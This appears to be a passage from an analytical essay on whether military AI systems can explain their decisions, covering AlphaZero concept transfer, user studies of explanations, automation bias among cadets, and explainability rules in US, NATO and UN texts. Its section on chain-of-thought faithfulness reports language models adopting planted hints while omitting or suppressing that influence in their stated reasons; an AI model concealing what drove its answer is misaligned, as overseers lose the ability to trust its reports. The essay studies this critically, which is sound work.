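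If the software compares routes by simulating what happens next, the staff can also read the sequence of moves it predicted for the route it preferred. In this case, the drone crosses the ridge, the enemy gun crews see it but hold their fire while it is above the village, and it reaches the launchers eight minutes later than it would have by the valley. Officers already argue about plans in much the same way, as a series of moves and replies. Reading the sequence would probably also have exposed the problem, because somebody would have asked why the gun crews weren't shooting.

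A line of play only partly explains the machine's choice. It is one of perhaps thousands, and the search may have favoured the route because of how the others turned out on average. The line also has to stop somewhere, and the value of the final position usually comes from the network, so part of the judgement remains opaque.

The reward table and the line of play seem the most useful of these methods to a headquarters, because each exposes an assumption that an officer can dispute without understanding the software. Neither would have shown the staff that the simulator was wrong about gunners and houses, but the staff would have known where to look for the error.

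### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

These methods describe a decision in terms people already use, such as radars, minutes and losses. A machine that has taught itself may also use ideas that people have no words for.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be read off AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. The overlap with human concepts may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most to its play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

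Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero and then tried to teach them to people. They decided against heatmaps, partly because a heatmap relates a single action to its immediate inputs and doesn't easily reveal an idea that runs through a series of moves.

They began with AlphaZero's search. For a given position, they took the line of play that the program preferred and a line that it rated lower. At each step along a line, the network's internal activity forms a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues looked for another list, v, that would separate the two lines:

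minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the worse one. The product v·z measures how strongly a concept is present, and this score must be at least as high all along the preferred line as on the worse one. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because setting every entry of v to zero satisfies it as written. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, keeps most entries at zero, so the concept contains little that is irrelevant. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

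This procedure produced far too many candidates, and many were familiar or applied to only one position. So Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from grandmasters' games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games, which left fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

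One surviving concept appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. AlphaZero pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, although most players would press the attack by capturing with a rook. Regrouping is slow and gives Black time to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The first grandmaster went from solving 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, the second from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, the third from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the fourth from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They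 improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do, but Schut and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. The study tested four grandmasters and had no comparison group, so they may have improved partly because the lesson encouraged them to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues doubt that this matters much for players who do so every day. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

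The grandmasters never received an explanation in words, either. Schut and colleagues describe some of the concepts, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully. An answer counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters got better at predicting the program, though they still missed more than half of its moves. It is also unclear whether the network relies on the concepts when it chooses a move. The list v separates better lines from worse ones, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many concepts could explain the same preference.

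For a military, this looks more like a course at a war college than a briefing before an attack. Officers might study the machine's choices for months and develop a feel for them. They would need good examples and a reliable way to tell whether the machine was right, and both are much easier to get in chess than in war.

### When the machine writes out its reasons

Language models appear to make it easier to learn a machine's strategy, because they can put their reasons into words. Many write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. If a headquarters used such a model to plan an operation, this text would be the obvious place to look for its strategy.

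Hill and Blair doubt that commanders will be able to understand the best machine plans. They warn that a system may offer a comforting rationalisation that has little to do with its computation, much as parents tell a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. In wartime, they add, commanders may be unable to tell a valid explanation from a fabricated one.

Researchers can measure part of this problem by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, so the hint very probably caused the change. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged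 that the answer depended on the hint.

It did so in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

How often the models acknowledged a hint's influence depended heavily on the type of hint. They did so 79.4% of the time when the suggested answer had supposedly come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The lower figures should concern a military staff, because a planning model will often have material that reveals which option the general prefers or which one the staff chose last week. If the same pattern holds there, the model may adopt that option and write a purely tactical justification for it.

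Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, using a rougher keyword search. The chains of thought mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answers about 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression. Some of it may be brevity, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out nearly everything. Either way, a commander who sees only the final recommendation would miss such an influence, so it seems sensible to give the staff the chain of thought as well.

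Training models to reason at length seems to help them describe what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary benchmark questions and looked for contradictions. A model might, for instance, answer yes when asked whether one hill is higher than another, answer yes again when the question is reversed, and give a plausible argument both times. Reasoning models again did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

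### How far to trust the percentages

At least three published studies have measured how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints. The rate was 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests several possible reasons for the difference from Chen and colleagues' result: the hints in the new study were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed.

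A model's faithfulness score depends partly on the method used to judge it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. One method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first and another ranked it seventh. The methods disagree partly because some count any mention of the hint, while others require the reasoning to depend on it. An army looking to buy the most faithful model could therefore choose a different one depending on the method used.

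Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several. Researchers can ask for an answer before the model has written any reasoning, replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, or insert an error and see whether the answer changes. If none of these changes affects the answer, the model probably didn't need the written reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), how much that reasoning contributes depends on the difficulty of the task, so results from easy problems may not apply to hard ones.

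These tests can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models and found that removing the chain of thought changed the more faithful model's answers less, when it should have changed them more. The chain of thought may also become less informative over time, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) indicates that better-pretrained models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

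A more direct approach is to treat a stated reason as a prediction about behaviour and test it. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in a model's explanation, rerun the model, and see whether its behaviour changes as the stated reasoning implies. An army could apply this test to any plan it can rerun.

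The message "avoiding radar" on the drone's control screen would pass that test, because the route does change when the engineer switches off the radar. The test can expose a false reason but can't show that a reason is missing. Planted hints reveal omissions, but only of what the researchers planted. Nobody would have planted the assumption that gunners spare aircraft above houses, because nobody knew the software had learned it.

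A machine can give a true account of its strategy, and people can often confirm that the account is true, but they have no reliable way to confirm that it is complete. This is a serious gap for weapons, because the account may omit that the strategy endangers a village.

### Commanders rationalise too

Kovite (2019) objects in *I, Black Box* that people aren't very good at explaining themselves either. Kovite, a military lawyer who worked for the American Red Cross, thinks critics of opaque machines overstate how well anyone understands human decisions on the battlefield.

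There is quite strong psychological evidence that people can give false accounts of their own choices. In one experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of laundry detergent. They gave many reasons, such as liking the box, but nobody mentioned the word pair. In another, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking them why. Participants noticed only 25% of the swaps, and those who missed them had no trouble explaining a choice they hadn't made.

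Kovite sees similar failures in war. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for a group of men, one of them armed, building a fighting position. Their commander authorised an air attack. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this probably affected what they saw. He argues that if researchers build machines that can explain their decisions, those decisions may be more transparent than human ones and easier to correct.

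This is a fair challenge to anyone who demands a perfect account from a machine but accepts a soldier's word. However, the experiments concern quick choices with hidden influences. Kovite acknowledges that people can identify what influenced them when it was noticeable and plausibly relevant. Many of the main influences on a planned operation, such as an order, a radar or a bridge, meet that description. A staff officer's explanation of a plan is therefore probably more accurate than a shopper's explanation of why they chose a detergent.

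A stated reason can also be useful even if it isn't why the person acted. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to pass on a warning of incoming American missiles. He later explained that five missiles seemed too few for a first strike, the detection system was new, the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast, and ground radars showed nothing. He also mentioned a gut feeling, and Kovite suspects that this decided it. Even if Kovite is right, other officers could check Petrov's stated reasons and agree that they supported the decision. Likewise, if the staff can find good reasons of their own for a machine's plan, they may not need the machine's real reasons to judge it. They do need the real reasons to predict what the machine will do next time, or to repair it.

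The comparison also depends on what institutions do with human accounts. An investigator can question an officer, check the answers against radio recordings and other witnesses, and return later with harder questions. In 2015 an American gunship struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing about 40 civilians. Before the attack, one of the crew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite rightly cites this as an example of circular reasoning. But because someone stated the reason, the crew had a chance to challenge it and others could later see exactly what was wrong with it.

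Questioning may work better on machines than on people in one respect. If the army has kept the software and its inputs, an engineer can reset the software to the moment of decision, change one fact and run it a thousand times, which nobody can do with an officer.

It is less clear whether training favours officers or machines. Armies can train officers to record their reasons before they act, which makes it harder to invent better ones afterwards. Engineers can train models too, and *Position* proposes rewarding them when their stated reasons match their behaviour. But both officers and models can learn to please whoever grades them, and Chua and Evans found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes its explanations less faithful.

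People differ from machines most in how they can be punished. An officer who lies to an inquiry can lose a career, which makes an honest account more likely when other evidence could expose a lie. When no such evidence exists, fear of punishment gives the officer a motive to lie about the attack. Software has no career to lose, and engineers can penalise only the false explanations they catch during training.

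Human accounts are worth more than Kovite's experiments suggest, mainly because other people can test them and hold the speaker to them. An officer who says "I held fire because there were children in the yard" gives colleagues a standard to apply the next time children are present. A model can write the same sentence and behave differently when someone rewords the prompt. Before relying on the model's explanation, an army would have to run many simulations with children present and see what the model did.

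## Do explanations help the people who supervise machines?

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. Suppose the control screen of the drone that flew over the village had shown an accurate message: "Gunners rarely fire at aircraft above houses." The supervisor would still have had to read it in time, see what was wrong with the plan and order the drone home. Experiments so far suggest that people can like an explanation, and even understand the machine better because of it, without making better decisions.

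### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA started its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2016, according to TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019). In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), listed questions that users of opaque systems need answered, such as "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" Slides for prospective contractors, which DARPA (2025) has put online, describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions and must "appropriately trust" it. An explanation that raised users' trust in both good and bad advice would therefore have failed.

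The programme worked on explaining recommendations to analysts and explaining an autonomous system's actions to its operator. It also studied the psychology of effective explanations, according to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Turek, a later manager of the programme, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that some 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies by 2021. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, while the rest completed the experiments alone, often on a website that pays people for small tasks.

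The users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could worsen it. Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. This would be the most valuable result for someone supervising a weapon, but other research partly contradicts it.

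Some of the programme's clearest successes helped engineers. People with an explanation tool beat the automated systems of the time at finding image classifiers sabotaged with a hidden trigger. Another team used explanation methods to check that a classifier was using the right parts of a picture, which raised its accuracy on similar types of aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%.

In one study, radiologists saw example scans chosen to explain how an algorithm diagnosed a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's diagnosis than at predicting the condition itself. A supervisor could likewise learn to predict what a targeting system will recommend without getting any better at recognising targets.

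DARPA at least tested its methods on people. Ashley Suh of MIT Lincoln Laboratory has warned that developers often call a system explainable without checking whether its intended users understand the explanations.

### Predicting a game-playing agent

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people understand software that has taught itself to play a simple war game. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched the software make 14 decisions. At each one it had to attack one of four objects, and it gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies.

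Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the software did. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw heatmaps of the game. A third group instead saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the software expected, much like the reward table for the drone's two routes. The last group saw both the heatmaps and the bars.

At the end, everyone described how the software made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005, so a gap this large would be rare if explanations made no difference). The bars seem to have contributed more than the heatmaps. People who saw bars scored significantly higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for heatmaps wasn't significant (p = 0.086).

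Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, also noticed a fault. The software predicted penalties for hitting its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned to do this during training, when it sometimes attacked at random, and continued to do it after the random attacks stopped.

However, no group got better at predicting the software's choices over the 14 decisions, and when the software made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than random guessing (25%). In one case, most people expected it to attack a tank that was threatening an ally, but it attacked a different enemy.

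On three decisions, the group given both explanations predicted the software's choice least accurately, and the group given none predicted it most accurately. Some people with both explanations had tried to consider everything on the screen, while people with none could simply guess that the software would attack the weakest enemy.

This is bad news for a commander who hopes that explanations will make an unconventional machine predictable, since its strange choices are the ones that need explaining. Fourteen decisions is very little practice, though. The participants also saw each explanation after the software had acted, so they could use it only to predict later moves. An officer reviewing a proposed attack would instead see the explanation before the attack and have to judge the plan.

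### Reasons that persuade

Earlier studies had often found that people made better decisions when an AI adviser explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. In such cases an explanation can raise the score just by persuading people to defer to the AI, and letting the AI decide alone would raise it further, so the improvement is a poor argument for keeping a human supervisor.

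Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, book reviews or answers to logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

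The AI's advice helped on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people who saw the AI's advice and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation made no significant difference (88%). The other tasks showed the same pattern. For reviews, explanations written by one of the researchers did not significantly improve the results either.

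These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, this raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews people found easy, so participants saw obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

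This may explain some of the conflict with Turek's conclusion that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. A bad reason helps people who know enough to recognise it as bad, but others may find it convincing. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A fluent language model can similarly write a plausible argument for a battle plan, even a bad one, and an officer with no other information about the valley would have little to check it against.

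Bansal and colleagues also tried a less persuasive kind of explanation. When the AI was unsure, it presented the case for its second choice as well as its first. People then agreed with uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, partly because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. Doubt may be enough for a weapon's supervisor who can call off an attack without losing much, so this method might work better for some weapons than it did in the beer-review task.

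The experiment was easier than war in another way. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could adjust how much they trusted the AI. An officer who approves a strike may wait weeks to learn who was in the building, or may never find out.

Other research also finds that explanations can make people more confident than they should be. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching scientific papers with reviewers, in which most participants found the highlighted text helpful but made statistically worse decisions with it. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* covers research suggesting that language models' explanations can also increase trust without increasing accuracy.

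### Friend or enemy?

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictures showed a friendly or an enemy aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

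People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The 16% figure is uncertain, because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching also isn't always a mistake. Participants had averaged just 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 50%, so many of them had good reason to want advice.

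Participants in the study were told either that their adviser had had "extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. They followed the well-tested adviser slightly more often. The study did not test explanations, which are a different kind of information.

Three years after that survey, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

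In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for differences such as age and background in AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the AI was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made hardly any difference to the public.

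Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be responsible. This is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% accuracy in practice against 52%. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it may not remove every advantage of this skill. The cadets' attention to testing was a sensible habit, but it could not help them here because the researchers made the well-tested adviser wrong as often as the other one. A manufacturer's false claim of thorough testing might have influenced them just as much.

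The study's figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. They indicate that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. But judging by the number of rounds counted, the calculation seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds weren't rejecting advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

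### What the Patriot crews needed to know

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its friend-or-foe identification, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An automated decision aid made an error, and established practice was to default to the automatic settings.

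If the screen had displayed an explanation for the error, such as "Speed and course match an enemy missile," it could have been faithful to the software's decision, but it would have given the crews another reason to fire. They needed to know that the friend-or-foe system could fail and that the object on the screen might be one of their own aircraft. Any warning they had received about this did not stop them from firing.

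That information is about the machine's reliability rather than why it made a particular decision. DARPA's list of questions included both "When do you fail?" and "Why did you do that?" An explanation of a single decision can answer the second question without answering the first.

Accounts of another disaster disagree about whether the crew trusted a machine too much or too little. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood cites an account that blames a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. If they are right, showing the crew the evidence for a civilian flight might have saved the airliner, because explanations make advice more persuasive and here the advice was correct.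 Wood thinks that opacity did not contribute to the shooting and that better communication between the people and units involved would have prevented it.

### Who benefits from an explanation

The evidence from user studies largely fits Wood's view that explanations help engineers more than soldiers. The reward bars in the war game helped people describe the software and notice a fault in it, but didn't make them better at predicting its next move. DARPA's tools found sabotaged classifiers. An engineer can spend a week investigating such a problem and then change the software.

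An explanation can't help during a mission that nobody is supervising, and Wood argues that explaining a weapon's decisions before launch doesn't work either, because nobody knows exactly what the weapon will meet, or from what angle and in what light. A full list of the factors that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit the one that turns out to matter.

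This is a good argument against trying to explain each decision in advance, but a weaker one against explaining a general tendency. "This drone tends to fly near houses" is short, applies to every flight and would be most useful before launch. DARPA also wanted explanations of this kind, covering a system's overall strengths and weaknesses and its likely future behaviour. Wood might point out that an engineer would have to discover the tendency, but the engineer's explanation would then help the commander decide whether to launch at all, as well as helping the designers.

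Wood worries that when a weapon has a person in or on the loop, a short explanation may leave out what the machine is getting wrong, while a long one takes too much time and may require an engineer's training to understand. Explanations might also lead an army to believe that anyone with general training can supervise any system, when Wood thinks safe use depends on close familiarity with a particular one. The experiments support the worry about length, since people with the most information in the war game did worst on some decisions. None of these studies tests the worry about training, which is a prediction about how armies will behave.

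Wood also fears that explainability will become a "check box", and that an army might approve a system because it produces explanations, without asking whether its supervisors can use them. Suh's complaint that developers rarely check this makes the fear credible. A better requirement would be evidence that supervisors who see the explanations stop more bad attacks than supervisors who see only the recommendation and a confidence score, without also stopping more good ones. Bansal and colleagues have already made a similar comparison for beer reviews, so a defence ministry should be able to make one for attacks.

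### Minutes or hours to decide

Much of Wood's case against giving supervisors explanations depends on the pace of combat. The case is strongest for a weapon like the Phalanx gun, whose operator may have only seconds to intervene, and less clear for a supervisor who has several minutes or a staff with an afternoon to review a plan.

A few minutes may not be enough time to use a detailed explanation. Participants in the war game had eight minutes for most decisions, with only four options, and were in no danger. The group given both kinds of explanation still missed the deadline 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Trained operators would be faster, but they would also face harder choices.

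Another reason to be careful about applying the aircraft experiments to a supervisor on the loop is that doing nothing had a different effect in them. Participants had to change their answer to follow bad advice, so doing nothing protected them from the machine's mistakes, but it would let through the mistakes of a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. The cadets' low error rate may therefore be weak evidence of how they would supervise an autonomous weapon.

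Hill and Blair doubt that supervision on the loop can work at machine speed. They argue that people will either approve whatever the machine proposes or slow it down to human speed and lose the advantage it was supposed to provide. They cite a 2024 simulation by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated to act on an AI's recommendations and slowed their decisions while they questioned its logic.

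Hill and Blair conclude from this that teaching people to be more sceptical of AI will conflict with the need for speed. But an hour of questioning is wasted only if the plan is sound, and well spent if leaders discover that it depends on sheltering behind civilians. To judge the delay, one would need to know whether the questioning improved decisions, not just that it slowed them. The leaders did at least avoid the uncritical acceptance that explanations encouraged in the online experiments, perhaps because far more was at stake.

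Explanations are most likely to help when a staff has hours to check them. If the drone's software predicts that enemy gunners will hold their fire above the village, an intelligence officer can compare the prediction with reports of earlier flights and telephone somebody who knows the area. The staff then have their own information for recognising a bad reason, as the readers of the book reviews did. This is a reasonable expectation, but none of these experiments tested it by giving a military staff hours to examine a machine's plan with and without an explanation.

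Even staff with a whole afternoon may have little time for each decision. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit that used Maven, a targeting system, to do as well with 20 people as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had done in the Iraq war. They add that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes, instead of hours or days, to get senior commanders information for their decisions, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. An officer who reviewed 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than five minutes for each. The enemy sometimes sets that pace, but an army also sets it when it decides how many attacks one person should review.

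## Do any military rules require explanation?

Since 2020, governments have written many rules about what people must understand about the military systems they use. The rules include words like "traceable", "understandable" and "explainable", but not always with the same meanings. Most of the rules are voluntary. Under most of them, people need to understand a system as a whole or anticipate its effects, and an officer could do both without knowing why the software chose a particular plan.

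### American rules

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, two of which bear on explanation. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of "the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and requires the methods, data sources and documents behind a system to be auditable. The "governable" principle covers the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (2025), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja compares these principles with six similar sets and describes them all as legally non-binding.

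The Pentagon's "traceable" principle therefore covers more than record-keeping. An auditor applying it to the drone that flew over the village would examine the simulator and the training data, where the fault lay. But the principle does not entitle a supervisor to an explanation of why the drone took a particular route.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has more force because the department's own staff must follow it. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. This is a modest demand, because an operator could understand every symbol on the screen and know how to recall the drone even if the only explanation shown were "avoiding radar".

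The US clarified its position in September 2026, when the UN expert group on autonomous weapons met in Geneva to finish its text. An automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the US delegate objecting that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and arguing that international humanitarian law contains no such norm. The US was willing to accept that people should understand a weapon well enough to follow the existing rules on attack.

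The Pentagon expects its staff to understand the technology, but the US government opposes making this a separate international duty. The two positions are consistent because a department can hold its staff to a higher standard than the law does, though it can also lower that standard on its own.

### NATO, Britain and two declarations

NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more explicit. One of its six principles is "Explainability and Traceability", under which military AI should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Allies are supposed to achieve this partly through procedures for reviewing and validating systems. The principle doesn't specify who must understand a system or how soon.

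Britain's defence ministry has a principle of "understanding", which applies to "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs". It therefore covers the plans that planning software produces. JSP 936, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the British principles into instructions for staff. Liivoja notes that one instruction is to identify everyone a system might affect, including the targets of an attack, and to assess whether its benefits justify the harm to each group. That would include the villagers under the drone's route. Staff would have to predict the route to identify them, but they wouldn't need to know the software's reason for it.

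In 2023 the United States sponsored a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which about 60 states have endorsed. The declaration doesn't mention explainability, but the endorsing states agree that military AI should have "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation, and that its users should understand what it can and can't do.

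The REAIM Blueprint for Action, from a September 2024 summit in South Korea, has the support of a similar number of states and comes closest of all these texts to requiring explanations of individual decisions. Under the Blueprint, people should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what a military AI system produces. But the Blueprint is voluntary, and an officer could arguably satisfy it by giving their own sound reasons for a machine's plan.

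Words like "appropriate" make these commitments hard to check. A NATO army could take "appropriately understandable" to require anything from a good manual to a full account of every recommendation. Liivoja complains that similar phrases about human involvement raise as many questions as they answer, but doubts that anyone can write a more precise rule that would suit every AI system. Rules about understanding may well be just as hard to make precise.

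### What the Red Cross wants to rule out

The International Committee of the Red Cross would go further than any of these governments. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It cannot bind states, but its views carry weight because it has long been a guardian of the law of armed conflict.

Read literally, this proposal is about explaining effects. Somebody should be able to say how a missile came to hit a house, for example, and this may require an account of the software's choices. But nobody needs to explain the route a missile took to a tank that everyone expected it to hit.

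In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* asked states to keep both a clause on predictability and explainability and a draft UN ban on autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit. The ICRC also wanted to forbid autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It illustrated the danger with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A weapon that can attack only warships makes fewer choices that need explaining, so such restrictions would reduce the need for explanations as well as the risk to civilians.

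### The UN clause that came and went

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The group decides by consensus, so any member state can block a text. Between 2024 and 2026 the group's chair revised a draft several times, repeatedly changing the clause on explanation.

In an early draft from the GGE on LAWS, states were to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". By December 2025, that wording was gone and the draft did not mention explainability. It said the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects. States were also to ensure, through testing and training, that people understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".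 Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for the old clause to be restored, arguing that human control is not meaningful without it.

The chair restored all four terms by June 2026, but applied them to how a weapon operates and functions. In August the chair proposed applying them to the weapon's effects too, and deleting the word "adequately". This was a far larger demand than the original clause, because how a weapon functions includes how it selects targets. States might have had to explain the software's choices as well as the results.

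### Arguments in Geneva

Pakistan made the most detailed case for the clause in the group's final week. Its delegate argued that a weapon must be predictable for people to judge its effects in advance, and reliable because their judgement means little unless the weapon consistently behaves as they anticipated. The delegate said traceability and explainability matter after an attack, because without them nobody can investigate it properly or hold individuals to account. Brazil divided the four terms in much the same way.

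So two of the clause's firmest supporters wanted explainability mainly for the inquiry after an attack, while others wanted it earlier. In a second UN transcript, also titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia asked for weapons explainable enough to inform human judgement. Britain wanted the weapons' behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide how to develop and use them. Britain also suggested dropping "traceable", which in technical usage largely overlaps with "explainable".

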